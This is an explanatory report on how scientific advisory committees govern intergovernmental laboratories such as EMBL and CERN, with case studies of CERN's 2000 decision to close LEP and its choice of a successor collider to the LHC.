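# Scientific advisory committees and peer review in intergovernmental research, and their use for a joint AI laboratory

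## What scientific advisory committees do in a shared laboratory

An intergovernmental laboratory is a research institution that several states found by treaty and pay for together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best known. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which operates telescopes in Chile, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has its headquarters in Heidelberg, are organized in much the same way. States set up such laboratories mainly to share costs that few would pay alone. Someone has to choose what the laboratory works on, but the governments that pay for it can seldom judge the science, and the scientists who can judge it often have a stake in the outcome.

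Most shared laboratories have a scientific advisory committee, a standing group of scientists that advises the governments' representatives, the head of the laboratory, or both. It advises on which lines of research, experiments and facilities should get money, staff and machine time, but it normally has no power to decide.

### Council, Director-General and committees

CERN's *Our Governance* describes the basic arrangement. A Council of delegates, who speak and vote for the member states, is the highest authority. It approves the programme, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General to manage the laboratory. Two committees assist the Council, one on money and one on science.

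EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), the treaty that ten founding states drew up, sets out the laboratory's voting rules. Each state sends up to two delegates but has one vote, whatever it pays. Contributions follow national income on a scale that the Council revises every three years. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the states present and voting, and those states must also supply two-thirds of the money, unless all but one of the states vote in favour. A few large contributors can therefore block a budget together, but one cannot do so alone. The ceiling on spending over several years, which affects the laboratory's future size, needs unanimity, so any state can veto it.

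A scientific advisory committee gives Council delegates a second opinion on the Director-General's plans. The Director-General writes most of what the Council votes on. At EMBL that includes the draft multi-year scheme and the budget. At CERN, the Director-General prepares proposals in every domain and then carries out the decisions, according to governance slides from CERN (2017). Delegates meet only once or a few times a year, and the full-time managers know far more than they do.

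At CERN, the finance committee advises on financial matters and approves the award of contracts. Like the larger Council, it is made up of delegates from the member states, and CERN's annual report lists one or more for each. Members of a scientific committee, by contrast, usually sit *ad personam*, as individuals who speak for no state or institution.

### Three kinds of advice

Scientists advise a shared laboratory on three sorts of question, and it is easy to run them together.

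The largest questions that scientific advisory committees consider are about long-term strategy, such as which big facility to build next, which to close and how to spread money over a decade. The Scientific Advisory Committee of European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, deals mostly with these questions. Its remit covers building up the facility's scientific capacity, making full use of it, and the developments it will need later. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee and ESO's Scientific Technical Committee also advise on strategy. Such decisions are rare and expensive, and they bind the laboratory for many years.

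Advisory committees also help choose individual experiments or missions, such as which detectors go on an accelerator or which spacecraft a space agency flies. CERN has separate committees for this, including one for experiments at the Large Hadron Collider and one for experiments at two older accelerators. Their chairs sit *ex officio* on the Scientific Policy Committee, so the people advising on strategy hear directly from those who scrutinise the experiments.

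The third kind of advice is about how to allocate machine time, such as nights on a telescope or days on an X-ray beam. Outside researchers submit many proposals, and panels of specialists score or rank them, which is what peer review means in this setting. Each award is small, and a good proposal that loses can be resubmitted in the next round.

Evidence about one kind of advice may not apply to another. Researchers can measure how consistently two panels rank the same hundred telescope proposals, but they cannot repeat the choice of a collider to see whether it would come out the same way. States also care more about some decisions than others. Few ministers will notice that an astronomer lost three nights of telescope time, but they do pay attention to where a new observatory is built.

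### Five questions to ask of any committee

Five questions show how much weight a committee is likely to carry:

1. Who appoints the members?
2. To whom do they report?
3. Do delegates sit in the room?
4. Does the laboratory publish the advice?
5. What happens when the council disagrees?

Under EMBL's founding agreement, the Council appoints distinguished scientists to the scientific advisory committee "in their own right", after considering a list from the Director-General. EMBL's *Rules Establising [sic] a Scientific Advisory Committee* (2010) provide for eighteen members with three-year terms. Members may serve two consecutive terms, then must leave for at least a year. The Council staggered the first appointments so that a third of the seats came up each year, so a majority of states that disliked the committee's views would need some time to replace it.

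Two features of the appointment procedure limit the committee's independence. The Director-General proposes the people who will assess the Director-General's own plans. And although no member represents a country, the rules require the Director-General to ask the national delegates on the Council for advice about candidates, which gives governments a fairly gentle influence before the list exists. According to EMBL's current description, *Scientific Advisory Committee*, the chair of the EMBO Council proposes the list jointly with the Director-General. EMBO is the molecular biologists' own organisation, whose proposals led to the laboratory, so at least the Director-General does not draw up the list alone.

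Other institutions choose committee members differently. EGO is the consortium behind the Virgo gravitational-wave detector in Italy, and its *Terms of Reference of the Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee (STAC)* (2011) lets the committee recommend its own new members. EGO's Council appoints them and sets the range of expertise they must cover. This limits the influence of management and governments, but the committee may keep choosing people like its existing members. Under the Euratom Treaty, on atomic energy in Europe, the Council of ministers appoints a committee of forty-two after consulting the Commission. The treaty's title *Institutional and Financial Provisions* provides that members serve in a personal capacity and that no one may bind them with instructions.

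EMBL's committee advises the Council, though the rules also require it to work in consultation with the Director-General. European XFEL's committee advises both its Council and its Management Board. A committee that reports to management can be frank about a failing project without alarming the funders, but the funders may then learn of the failure late.

The committee's ordinary work includes reviewing the EMBL Programme, the laboratory's multi-year plan. Staff draft the plan, and the committee examines it on the Council's behalf. According to EMBL, the committee considers whether the plans are feasible and pioneering and make the best use of the laboratory's strengths. The Council then approves the final version. The committee meets at least twice a year and may call on other experts.

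The committee's rules do not cover attendance by delegates, publication, or disagreement. They leave procedure to the committee, and practice has settled some of these matters. EMBL has published two to four *Unit Review Summaries* a year since 2018. In March 2026 a panel of fifteen international experts, three of them from the advisory committee, reviewed the laboratory's training programme over three days with several observers present. EMBL (2026) published a summary with the Director General's response, so outsiders can see what the reviewers recommended and how management replied. There is no comparable practice for disagreement. The Council may reject the advice, and neither the agreement nor the committee's rules require it to explain why. Euratom's treaty goes further by making consultation compulsory on certain matters, but it does not make the advice binding.

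### How far should experts decide?

Behind these rules lies an argument from the early 1960s about whether anyone other than scientists should steer science at all.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic defence of letting scientists direct their own work. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares them to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces fit. If they all work in sight of one another, each can see every new piece go in and look for the next step it makes possible, without anyone planning the result. Under a single director, their joint effort would shrink to what one mind can manage. Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's published results, and that central direction would bring progress almost to a halt.

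Polanyi argued that scientific opinion should decide who gets research money. No scientist understands more than a fraction of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these areas of competence overlap all the way from astronomy to medicine. The overlaps spread common standards across science, which makes it possible to compare distant fields and move funds towards the more promising ones. Polanyi thought it did not matter whether the money was public or private, as long as it followed scientific opinion. He conceded that this opinion can be wrong and can suppress original work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking.

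Polanyi's main historical example is a set of expert committees that failed, although his argument can seem at first to support strong ones. In 1945 the body that distributed state money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. The academy's committees, whose members included Polanyi, drew up lists that he found vague and trivial. A circular went out a year later, and the universities seem to have taken almost no notice. He concluded that no central authority, even one made up of the best scientists, can improve on choosing the most able people and letting them work. This is weak evidence for so general a claim, because it is one episode told by a participant who had opposed the scheme from the start. The universities were also free to ignore the circular, which would explain its lack of effect just as well.

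Polanyi's argument applies least well to a shared laboratory's choice of facility. The helpers in his jigsaw analogy can try many pieces at once, but member states that can afford only one large machine have to choose it together and in advance, which is the kind of central decision he distrusted. He also explicitly set aside industrial and governmental laboratories. His argument applies best to the allocation of machine time, where many independent groups propose work in the light of each other's results.

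Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, started from the scarcity that Polanyi's account leaves out. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) argued that if scientists would not choose between fields, legislators and budget offices would do it for them. He divided his criteria into two groups. The internal criteria, which only specialists can judge, are whether a field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The three external criteria concern why society should pay for the field at all, and the field cannot settle them for itself. The first is technological merit, or usefulness for some worthwhile technical end. The second is scientific merit, which he defined as how much the field illuminates neighbouring fields. The third is social merit, the field's contribution to human welfare and values, including cooperation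 between nations.

This led Weinberg to complain that on expert panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Oceanographers asked about oceanography, for example, will recommend more of it. He proposed adding people from neighbouring fields, so that a panel on high-energy physics would include some low-energy physicists. This brings him closer to Polanyi than their reputations suggest. Both trusted the judgement of scientists in neighbouring fields, though Weinberg wanted to secure it through the panel's membership, while Polanyi expected it to operate by itself. EMBL's agreement partly follows Weinberg's approach by asking for members from both inside and outside molecular biology. In a 1964 sequel, Weinberg went further for applied work, arguing that a panel should include non-scientists when it decides how much research, as against engineering or production,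 would best serve a practical goal.

Weinberg then graded specific fields, giving molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics, CERN's subject, did poorly on all three external criteria, although he would have raised its social mark for a giant accelerator built jointly by East and West. Victor Weisskopf, then Director-General of CERN, replied in *Two Open Letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), an exchange printed in *Physics Today*. He accepted the criteria but disputed Weinberg's assessment of high-energy physics. He argued that the field could not be remote from the rest of science because it studies the structure of the proton and the neutron, the basis of all matter. Weinberg answered that few other sciences were waiting for its results, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom had been holding up all of physical science.

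The exchange shows that better criteria do not remove the need to consider who applies them. Weisskopf and Weinberg agreed on the criteria but reached different answers, and each favored his own field. Weisskopf admitted that his enthusiasm for international collaboration was unsurprising given his post at CERN. Weinberg admitted to a passion for nuclear energy, which he had rated highly.

For a shared laboratory, Polanyi's position implies that governments should supply the money and let scientific opinion direct it. Weinberg's implies that specialists and governments should divide the decisions. Specialists should have nearly the last word on machine time, which depends mainly on whether the field is ready and the researchers are competent, and a strong voice on experiments. They can also judge whether a new facility will work and whether the field is ready for it, but governments should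 help decide whether it deserves the money more than other uses do. Weinberg limited this argument to "Big Science". He was happy for society to support small-scale work that failed every external test, provided the field was ready and the researchers were competent.

Weinberg (1964), in the *Physics Today* printing of *Criteria for scientific choice*, separates scientific choice, which is between fields, from institutional choice, which is between the universities, government laboratories and firms that receive the money. His criteria were meant for scientific choice. The distinction matters where states are involved because governments often bargain over something like institutional choice, namely whose territory and institutes will benefit.

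### Insulation

Insulation means rules that make it harder for member states to trade scientific choices for national advantage. Vote trading is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose one state wants a new instrument that its own industry would build, and another wants a research station on its territory. Each votes for the other's project, and both pass, though neither might have been approved on its merits.

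Several of the rules described above insulate the laboratory from political pressure. Personal appointment and staggered terms protect the committee. EMBL's staff may neither seek nor receive instructions from any government. A contribution scale tied to national income stops a state from cutting its share because it dislikes one experiment. But the spending ceiling requires a unanimous vote, which gives every state bargaining power. Member states may also make gifts on top of their contributions, which could tilt the programme towards what the donor prefers. The Council can refuse a gift as inconsistent with the laboratory's purposes only by a two-thirds majority.

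Delegates who are kept out of the committee's discussions do not hear the reasons for its advice. A government that does not understand why its money goes to one project over another may stop trusting the process or stop paying. But if delegates sit in on every discussion, committee members may soften what they say or start to guess what each government wants to hear.

Most laboratories try to give their advisory committee some independence from the funders while keeping the funders informed. EGO's Council sets the questions for each meeting of its committee. The committee hears the scientists in an open session and drafts its report in a closed one, and its chair may normally attend the open part of Council meetings as an observer. The report goes to the people it affects only after the Council approves it, so the funders see it before the scientists under review do. CERN's *Council rules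 of procedure* give the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee a place at every type of Council meeting, so delegates can question the chair in person about the advice without attending the scientists' discussions. Such rules cannot guarantee that the advice will withstand pressure when a large project involves both a national interest and a tight budget. A recurring question in the cases is whether a laboratory can protect its committee from that pressure and still keep its member governments informed.

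## CERN's Scientific Policy Committee and the closure of LEP in 2000

CERN has settled in writing whether government delegates may listen in on its scientific advisers, a matter EMBL leaves to practice. CERN also has a well-documented case from the autumn of 2000, when its advisers could not agree on the large and expensive question of whether to close LEP.

CERN has had a Scientific Policy Committee since its founding. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the Council to have this committee and a Finance Committee, and to set their terms of reference by a two-thirds majority of all member states. Abolishing either committee would require a treaty amendment accepted in writing by every member state. The Council can change the Scientific Policy Committee's rules much more easily, and has done so several times.

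### Remit and members

The committee advises the Council on all scientific matters, under terms of reference that took effect on 1 November 2023 (CERN, 2023). Its main subjects are research priorities, the division of effort between CERN and outside institutes, the Medium-Term Plan, and the scientific side of the European Strategy for Particle Physics, through which the Council sets the field's long-term direction. It also checks CERN's achievements against the annual goals and comments on candidates for the senior posts that the Council fills. The Director-General must give it the information and support it needs. The committee can decide only how it runs itself and whether to set up temporary working groups.

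The Council appoints scientists of the highest standing to the committee for a single four-year term. They serve in a personal capacity and may not sit on the committee while they belong to a state's Council delegation. The *ex officio* members are the chairs of CERN's experiment committees, of its Machine Advisory Committee, and of the committee that advises on future flagship projects (at present the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider). The chairs of two European bodies, one for future accelerators and one for the directors of large particle physics laboratories, also sit *ex officio*. All *ex officio* members have full votes and may report on their own committees' work, but they may not vote as those committees' representatives.

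Every two years the Council convenes a seven-person Selection Committee to find new members for the Scientific Policy Committee. The Scientific Policy Committee names three of the seven from its current or former members. The other four are a former President of the Council, who takes the chair, a former Director-General, and the former chairs of the European accelerator committee and of the European Physical Society's particle physics division. Governments and several groups of physicists may suggest names, but the Selection Committee proposes only one candidate for each vacancy. The Council can refuse a candidate, but it has no list of alternatives from which to pick a national favourite.

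The committee draws up a shortlist of candidates for its chair, which cannot include *ex officio* members, and holds a secret ballot. The winner needs the support of two-thirds of all members, including those who are absent. The Council then appoints the chair for a one-year term, renewable twice.

### How the rules changed

The first committee had eight members. Four were Nobel laureates and a fifth won the prize later, according to CERN's *Welcome to the Scientific Policy Committee*. CERN's *Membership of the Scientific Policy Committee* lists Niels Bohr, who served until 1962, and Patrick Blackett among the first members. Delegates would have found it awkward to overrule such people, whatever the rules were.

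Under CERN's *Scientific Policy Committee Revised Terms of Reference* (2008), the committee kept a confidential list of at least twenty possible members, to which delegates could suggest additions. When a seat fell vacant, the committee voted by secret ballot on whom to recommend, and the Council appointed that person. Terms lasted three years and could normally be renewed once, or more in exceptional cases. One Italian member, M. Calvetti, had served from July 1998 to December 2007 under earlier rules.

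CERN's *Report of the Working Group on the procedure for future elections* (2009) records that in the Council's 2007 discussions, before it approved these rules, government delegations wanted the Council to have a part in choosing both the chair and the members. The Council gained a modest role. The 2008 rules let the President of the Council attend the meetings where the committee made its choices, and the 2009 report added that delegations would receive more information about the candidates. The Council could also interview the committee's nominee for chair and ask for another if a straw vote suggested that the nominee would fail.

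The 2023 rules made more changes. They gave the Selection Committee the job of choosing members, replaced renewable terms with a single term, and added a vice-chair and a new kind of meeting. They also explicitly barred delegates from membership, whereas the 2008 text had specified only that members did not represent their countries.

CERN's 2023 terms do not explain the changes, so the reasons have to be inferred. The Selection Committee seems to be a fuller answer to what delegations asked for in 2007, since a committee that picks its own members can become insular. The new arrangement brings in outsiders, but most of them have left office, so serving delegates still have no vote on the shortlist. Members serve a single four-year term, so they have no reason to please whoever controls reappointment, but they leave perhaps just as they have come to know the laboratory well.

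### Who may be in the room

Each member state may appoint a Council delegate or adviser, ideally with a scientific background, to observe the committee as a "scientific delegate". Associate members, which have a more limited status, may also appoint one. The committee has four meeting modes, which determine whether these delegates can stay.

| Mode | Purpose | Who may attend besides the members |
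|---|---|---|
| Normal | Presentations and discussion of the science and CERN's plans | Scientific delegates, President of the Council, Finance Committee chair, Director-General, directors, department heads |
| Topical | Informal discussion of one subject between members and scientific delegates | Scientific delegates, President of the Council, Finance Committee chair, Director-General |
| Restricted | Senior appointments, choice of the committee's chair and vice-chair, report on closed discussions | President of the Council, Finance Committee chair, Director-General |
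| Closed | Frank assessment of scientific issues and CERN's activities | Nobody by right |

Scientific delegates hear the same presentations as the committee and can watch its members question the management, but they must leave before the members assess what they have heard. The Director-General must also leave the closed sessions, so that members can judge the Director-General's plans freely. The chair may invite others to any type of session. Five member states can together call a topical meeting, which gives governments that feel badly informed a way to ask for more information.

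CERN's *Draft Agenda* (2025) for the committee's December 2025 meeting, for example, set aside just under six hours over two days for normal sessions, including reports from the experiment committees, the Director-General and the team planning the next collider. It allotted two hours and twenty minutes to closed sessions, followed by an hour and a half for a restricted session. It ended with a short normal session for delegates to hear a report on what had happened in their absence.

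At every Council session, the chair summarises the committee's discussion and conveys its recommendations. The chair also belongs to the small President's Group, which prepares Council meetings. Even so, the Finance Committee has more formal power. Under the Council rules that CERN (2023) adopted the same year, a proposal that needs the Finance Committee's approval goes back for revision if the committee refuses it, and the Council may normally vote on it only after a second refusal. The Scientific Policy Committee cannot delay a vote like this. Its papers also stay confidential unless someone decides otherwise, so physicists outside the room may learn what it recommended without learning why.

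### How the United Kingdom prepares its delegates

Some governments consult their own physicists before Council meetings, so their delegates do not depend on the Scientific Policy Committee for all their scientific advice. Britain does this through a committee that, according to UKRI's *UK Committee on CERN (UKCC)*, meets shortly before each of the four yearly rounds of Council meetings. It discusses the likely agenda items, briefs the British delegations to the Council and the Finance Committee, and agrees a national line where possible.

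In September 2025 the British committee on CERN had twenty members, eight of them university researchers. The others came from the science ministry, the foreign ministry, the national research funder UKRI and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the part of UKRI that funds particle physics. The British delegate may therefore arrive in Geneva with a position on a scientific question before the chair of CERN's committee has reported on it. This makes delegates better informed, but it also gives each country's physicists a second chance to press a case that went badly in the international committee.

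The two channels partly overlap. The British committee includes Philip Burrows of Oxford, who is probably the P. Burrows in CERN's list of Scientific Policy Committee members for 2023 to 2028. The 2023 rules exclude members of Council delegations but not people who advise those delegations at home.

### How an experiment gets approved

A team proposing an individual experiment first takes its case to the experiment committee that covers the machine it needs. CERN's *Minutes of the 56th meeting* (2000) show the routine of the committee for the LEP collider. In an open session, the accelerator staff reported on the machine and the four experimental teams presented their results. The committee then discussed these presentations in closed session.

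The Director-General, Luciano Maiani, attended the experiment committee's closed session, along with the research director, Roger Cashmore, and the head of the project to build LEP's replacement. An experiment committee advises the management, so the managers have a reason to listen. The Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council about the management, so its closed sessions leave the managers out.

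The experiment committee's view then goes to the Research Board, a senior internal body. According to CERN's *Minutes of the 233rd Meeting of the Research Board* (2020), nineteen people attended the board's June 2020 meeting, which the Director-General chaired. In 2000 the board also had at least one independent member from a university. The Scientific Policy Committee mostly follows this process through reports from the experiment committees' chairs, and becomes directly involved when a decision about one experiment affects the whole programme.

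### The hints at LEP

LEP, the Large Electron–Positron collider, began running in 1989 in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. By 2000 CERN had arranged to close it at the end of September and install the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in the same tunnel. The LHC would reach much higher energies, but builders could not finish the work in the tunnel while LEP was running.

The Higgs boson was the one particle still missing from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of matter's basic constituents, and the theory did not predict its mass. LEP could produce a Higgs boson only together with a Z boson, so each collision needed enough energy for both. A Z boson has a mass of about 91 GeV, the unit physicists use for particle energies and masses, so collisions at about 206 GeV could produce a Higgs boson of up to roughly 115 GeV.

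That summer the operators pushed LEP beyond its normal limits, since it no longer mattered much if something broke. One of the four detectors, ALEPH, recorded a few more events than expected near 114 GeV. The experiment committee and the Research Board both recommended more time, and CERN's *LEP shutdown postponed by one month* (2000) announced on 14 September that Maiani had extended the run to 2 November. The extension was the longest the LHC's construction schedule allowed, and it would about double the data at the highest energies. Nobody seems to have objected, since the advice was close to unanimous and the cost was low.

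By 3 November the combined excess had grown from 2.2 standard deviations, or sigma, in early September to 2.9. Physicists use sigma to express how far a result lies from what ordinary background collisions would produce. Background alone would produce an excess of at least 2.9 sigma about twice in a thousand tries. The convention for claiming a discovery is 5 sigma, which background alone would produce about three times in ten million.

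The four teams asked to run for about six more months in 2001. The experiment committee examined the evidence closely and had many doubts. Much of the signal came from ALEPH, at 3.4 sigma, while L3 had 1.8, OPAL had 1.3, and DELPHI saw only background. The weights given to individual events changed as the teams recalibrated their detectors, and L3's most striking event was so close to a selection limit that it might be excluded. But the signal had strengthened as data came in, had appeared in more detectors, and would survive the loss of any single event. The committee also noted that lower-energy data from 1998 and 1999 showed no such excess, which made a hidden flaw in the method seem less likely.

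The committee put the odds that there was a Higgs boson near 115 GeV at about even, a much more cautious estimate than one might infer from the "two in a thousand" figure. If the particle was there, a further run would probably bring the evidence to about 5.3 sigma, but there was roughly a 20 per cent chance that its mass was slightly too high for one more year to settle the matter. Together, these estimates give about a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in 2001. Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reported the chance of reaching 5 sigma as 50:50, but that was the committee's estimate of the chance that the particle existed at that mass.

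### What another year would cost

Excavation for the LHC would soon reach LEP's tunnel. If LEP kept running, CERN would have to stop the digging, break contracts and pay penalties. Estimates of the cost ranged from 100 to 120 million Swiss francs. In *CERN in the year 2000*, his slides for the December Council, Maiani (2000) gave 110 million, about a tenth of the laboratory's annual budget. Of this, 40 million was for running LEP and 70 million was for penalties, rescheduling and similar costs. He estimated that the LHC would be delayed by about a year, warned that a shrinking workforce would make postponed work harder to do, and asked what would happen to agreements with the non-member states helping to build the machine.

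Physics World reported rumours at CERN that engineering problems would delay the LHC whether or not LEP kept running. Lyn Evans, who led the LHC project, disagreed and saw a serious chance that running LEP would push the first physics run from 2006 to 2007. Maiani acknowledged in his own slides that civil engineering was delayed by about six months, so the rumours had some basis.

### Three committees without an answer

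The experiment committee concluded that an extension would be justified if only LEP and its running costs were considered. But it also recognised that an extension could seriously harm the LHC, so it reached no consensus to recommend one.

The Research Board debated the question for hours without agreeing. The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* reported that a LEP physicist had heard of a vote of nine to nine with one abstention, which CERN would not confirm. The Scientific Policy Committee was also "split down the middle", according to Physics World. Both debates took place between 3 and 7 November.

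Maiani decided with his directors to close LEP. In Maiani and Cashmore (2022), a recollection published in *Higgs10* more than twenty years later, he quotes a letter he had written by 4 November to George Kalmus, the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee. He feared that in September 2001 CERN would have a signal of perhaps 3.5 to 4 sigma, worse finances and a delayed LHC, and he wrote, "I am not going to go this way." If the dates are right, he had made up his mind while CERN's consultations were still under way. He may have expected the other committees to divide as the first one had, but the letter makes it hard to believe that the later discussions influenced him much.

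The two men also describe the experiment committee's verdict as "not conclusive". This describes the evidence fairly but omits the committee's view that, on LEP's merits alone, the extra year would be worth having.

CERN's *LEP shuts down after eleven years forefront research* (2000) announced on 8 November that the machine had been switched off for the last time. Technical staff learned of the closure from the press release. The staff association complained that the procedure was unclear and that the Director-General no longer listened to the scientific community. According to Swissinfo, 1,400 people signed a petition against the closure. Belen Gavela, the independent member of the Research Board, said she had heard no serious scientific argument for closing LEP.

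Physicists working on the LHC mostly took the other side. Peter Jenni, spokesman for one of its experiments, thought it would be wrong to put the LHC's science at risk. Even Evans told the New York Times that he would have advised continuing if the experiment had been a small tabletop device.

The member states' delegates had the last chance to intervene when they met as the Committee of Council on 17 November, but they could not agree to reverse the Director-General's decision to close LEP. In their statement, printed in CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001), they noted the request to continue and the divided views in the scientific committees, and supported the Director-General "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme". CERN was already dismantling the machine by the Council's session of 15 December (CERN, 2000).

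The decision therefore depended on the default programme, which is what continues to be funded unless people agree to change it. CERN's committees had agreed long before that LEP would stop in 2000, so a tie meant closure. If the plan had been to run LEP until the Council voted to stop, the same divided committees and undecided delegates would have kept it running.

### What later data showed

The hint of a Higgs boson weakened as the teams refined their analysis. In July 2001 they published a joint paper, *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP*, which put the chance that background alone would produce the excess at 3.4 per cent, up from about 0.2 per cent the previous November. In December CERN (2001) reported that Maiani had told the Council that new physics was a less likely explanation than it had first seemed. The final paper, published in 2003 under the same title, put the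 figure at 9 per cent at 115 GeV, which is well within the range of chance.

In July 2012 the LHC experiments announced a Higgs boson at about 125 GeV. LEP would have needed about 216 GeV to make one together with a Z, and the accelerator staff had hoped to reach 208 GeV in 2001. LEP would therefore not have found the Higgs in the extra year, and the signal would most likely have faded as data accumulated.

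Maiani turned out to be right about the particle, but nobody could have known that in November 2000, when the committee thought the odds were even. The fear that delaying the LHC by a year would do great harm looks weaker in hindsight, since the machine first circulated a beam in 2008, three years after the planned date. Nobody can say whether another year of LEP would have delayed it further. Gavela had also argued that even if the signal vanished in 2001, physicists would have a quick answer to a basic question. After CERN closed LEP, they waited more than a decade for that answer.

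### What is a divided committee worth?

The advisers disagreed about less than the votes suggest. The experiment committee set out the strength of the signal, the likely result of another run and the chance that the run would settle nothing, and it recorded no dispute about those figures. Its members disagreed about how much harm to the LHC a 40 per cent chance of a discovery could justify. Weinberg would have recognised the problem, since specialists in one machine's physics have no special authority on what the laboratory should give up for it.

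The figures mattered to the decision, even though the committee made no recommendation. Cashmore said the management would probably have kept LEP running if the signal had reached 4.5 sigma. Being told only that the committee had failed to agree would have been almost useless to him.

But a split also gives power to the management, particularly to whoever drew up the existing plan. Because the Scientific Policy Committee split evenly, Maiani did not have to overrule it. Had it voted two to one for an extension, he could still have closed LEP, but he would have had to justify the decision to delegates who knew that their own advisers disagreed with him. The even split gave the delegates no reason to challenge a Director-General who had already decided.

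The three divided committees should not count as three independent opinions. Maiani and Cashmore attended the experiment committee's closed discussion, and both had a part in what followed. Evans also attended, as did Patrick Janot, LEP's physics coordinator, who later warned publicly that CERN would look ridiculous if an American laboratory found the particle first. The loudest disagreements were between people who worked on LEP and people who were waiting for the LHC. Rules that bar delegates and forbid members to represent their countries do not protect against this, because the interests at stake were professional rather than national.

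The committee could deadlock again under its current rules, because it still aims for consensus and otherwise decides by simple majority, with no casting vote for the chair. The rules do require the chair to summarise the discussion for the Council as well as convey the recommendation, so delegates have some chance of learning why members disagreed. The experiment committee's minutes from 2000 are a better model than a summary given in a closed meeting. They set out the arguments on each side, the odds, and exactly where agreement ended, so a delegate without a physics degree could have read them and seen that the remaining choice was about money and priorities.

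## CERN's choice of its next collider, 2020 to 2026

Physicists and governments have spent six years choosing a successor to the LHC and have not yet decided, whereas CERN's advisers had only days in 2000 to consider the dispute over running LEP for one more year. CERN plans to run the LHC until 2041. The leading candidate to succeed it is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring about 91 kilometres round that would pass beneath France, Switzerland and Lake Geneva.

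CERN would build the FCC in two stages. The first machine, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, as LEP did, but at higher energies and with far more collisions. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026), it is expected to produce 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years, enough to measure the particle much more precisely than the LHC can. A proton collider, the FCC-hh, could replace it in the same tunnel from the 2070s. For now, governments have to decide only on the first machine.

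### How physicists write the European Strategy

The CERN Council approved its first European Strategy for Particle Physics in 2006 and updated it in 2013, 2020 and 2026. The strategy covers the whole field in Europe, including experiments that CERN does not run. For each update, the Council convenes the European Strategy Group, a temporary working group that gathers physicists' views and drafts a text for the Council's approval, according to the *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026).

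The Council appoints the Strategy Group and the Strategy Secretary who coordinates its work. The Secretary for this update was the physicist Karl Jakobs. Members included Jorgen D'Hondt, the director of Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025) records that when Hugh Montgomery finished his term as chair of the Scientific Policy Committee, the Council gave him a seat on the group from January 2026 until the end of the process. The same document records that the President of the Council, Costas Fountas, attended the week in which the group drafted its recommendations. By contrast, government delegates must leave the Scientific Policy Committee's closed sessions.

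Physicists had several chances to influence the result. They sent in 263 written submissions, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026), and debated the rival machines at an open symposium in Venice in June 2025. A briefing book on the physics followed in October, and the particle physicists of each country put forward their preferred options. The group then met in Ascona, Switzerland, from 1 to 5 December to write its recommendations, according to CERN's *European Strategy update reaches key milestone* (2025). The Council received them a week later.

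In its remit of June 2024, the Council had asked the group to plan for advances in fundamental physics "in particular through the realisation of a next collider at CERN". The group had to name a preferred machine and list alternatives in order of priority, in case the first choice proved unfeasible or uncompetitive. Nobody asked the group whether the money would do more good in another science, which Weinberg thought a field could not judge for itself. Under CERN's procedure, only the member governments can ask that question.

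### The feasibility study and its reviewers

The 2020 update gave an electron–positron "Higgs factory" the highest priority among future colliders but did not specify its location or whether it should be a ring. It also recommended that Europe investigate the technical and financial feasibility of a proton collider at CERN with at least seven times the LHC's energy, and treat the Higgs factory as a possible first stage. The Council approved a study with an initial budget of 100 million Swiss francs over five years, according to CERN's *The Future Circular Collider* (2025), slides that Fountas prepared for an FCC meeting in Vienna.

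Paying for one detailed study probably influenced the later comparison. In December 2025, the Strategy Group explained its preference for the FCC-ee by citing the collider's demonstrated feasibility, well-defined cost and plausible funding scenarios, all of which came from the work that the Council had commissioned. In September 2025, CERN's staff were still presenting "preliminary funding models" for the other colliders (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Third Session of the Council*, 2025).

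Two expert panels reviewed the study at its halfway point. *Future Circular Collider* (Gutleber 2024) lists their members and tasks. Andrew Parker of Cambridge chaired a Scientific Advisory Committee of fourteen, which judged the scientific and technical results and was separate from CERN's standing Scientific Policy Committee. Its members included accelerator specialists, particle physicists, and people from the French electricity company and the company behind the Fréjus road tunnel. One of the physicists, Belen Gavela, had objected to the closure of LEP. Norbert Holtkamp of Stanford led a Cost Review Panel of ten, which examined the cost and financial feasibility of the first stage. Its members included a Finnish state auditor and a representative of the German Cancer Research Centre. Weinberg had also wanted outsiders on such panels, but from neighbouring sciences.

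The reviewers worked from October 2023 to February 2024. They found no technical problem that would stop the project and made 80 recommendations. Engineers considered these when they redesigned the injector, the chain of smaller accelerators that feeds the main ring, and cut its energy needs to a third. Reviewers can advise well on a question like this, where engineers could still change the design cheaply and no country's interests depended on the old one.

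CERN issued the final report on 31 March 2025. About 1,500 people from 162 institutes contributed to it, and they considered at least 100 scenarios before choosing the ring's size and position. CERN stressed that the report did not commit any member state to building anything.

The Scientific Policy Committee, the Finance Committee and independent expert committees then reviewed the report for the Council. According to CERN (2025), the independent experts said that the FCC appeared technically feasible on the documentation they had seen, and that they had found no showstopper so far. The announcement gives no separate conclusions from the Scientific Policy Committee or the Finance Committee, so outside readers cannot tell from it whether these standing advisers to the Council had reservations.

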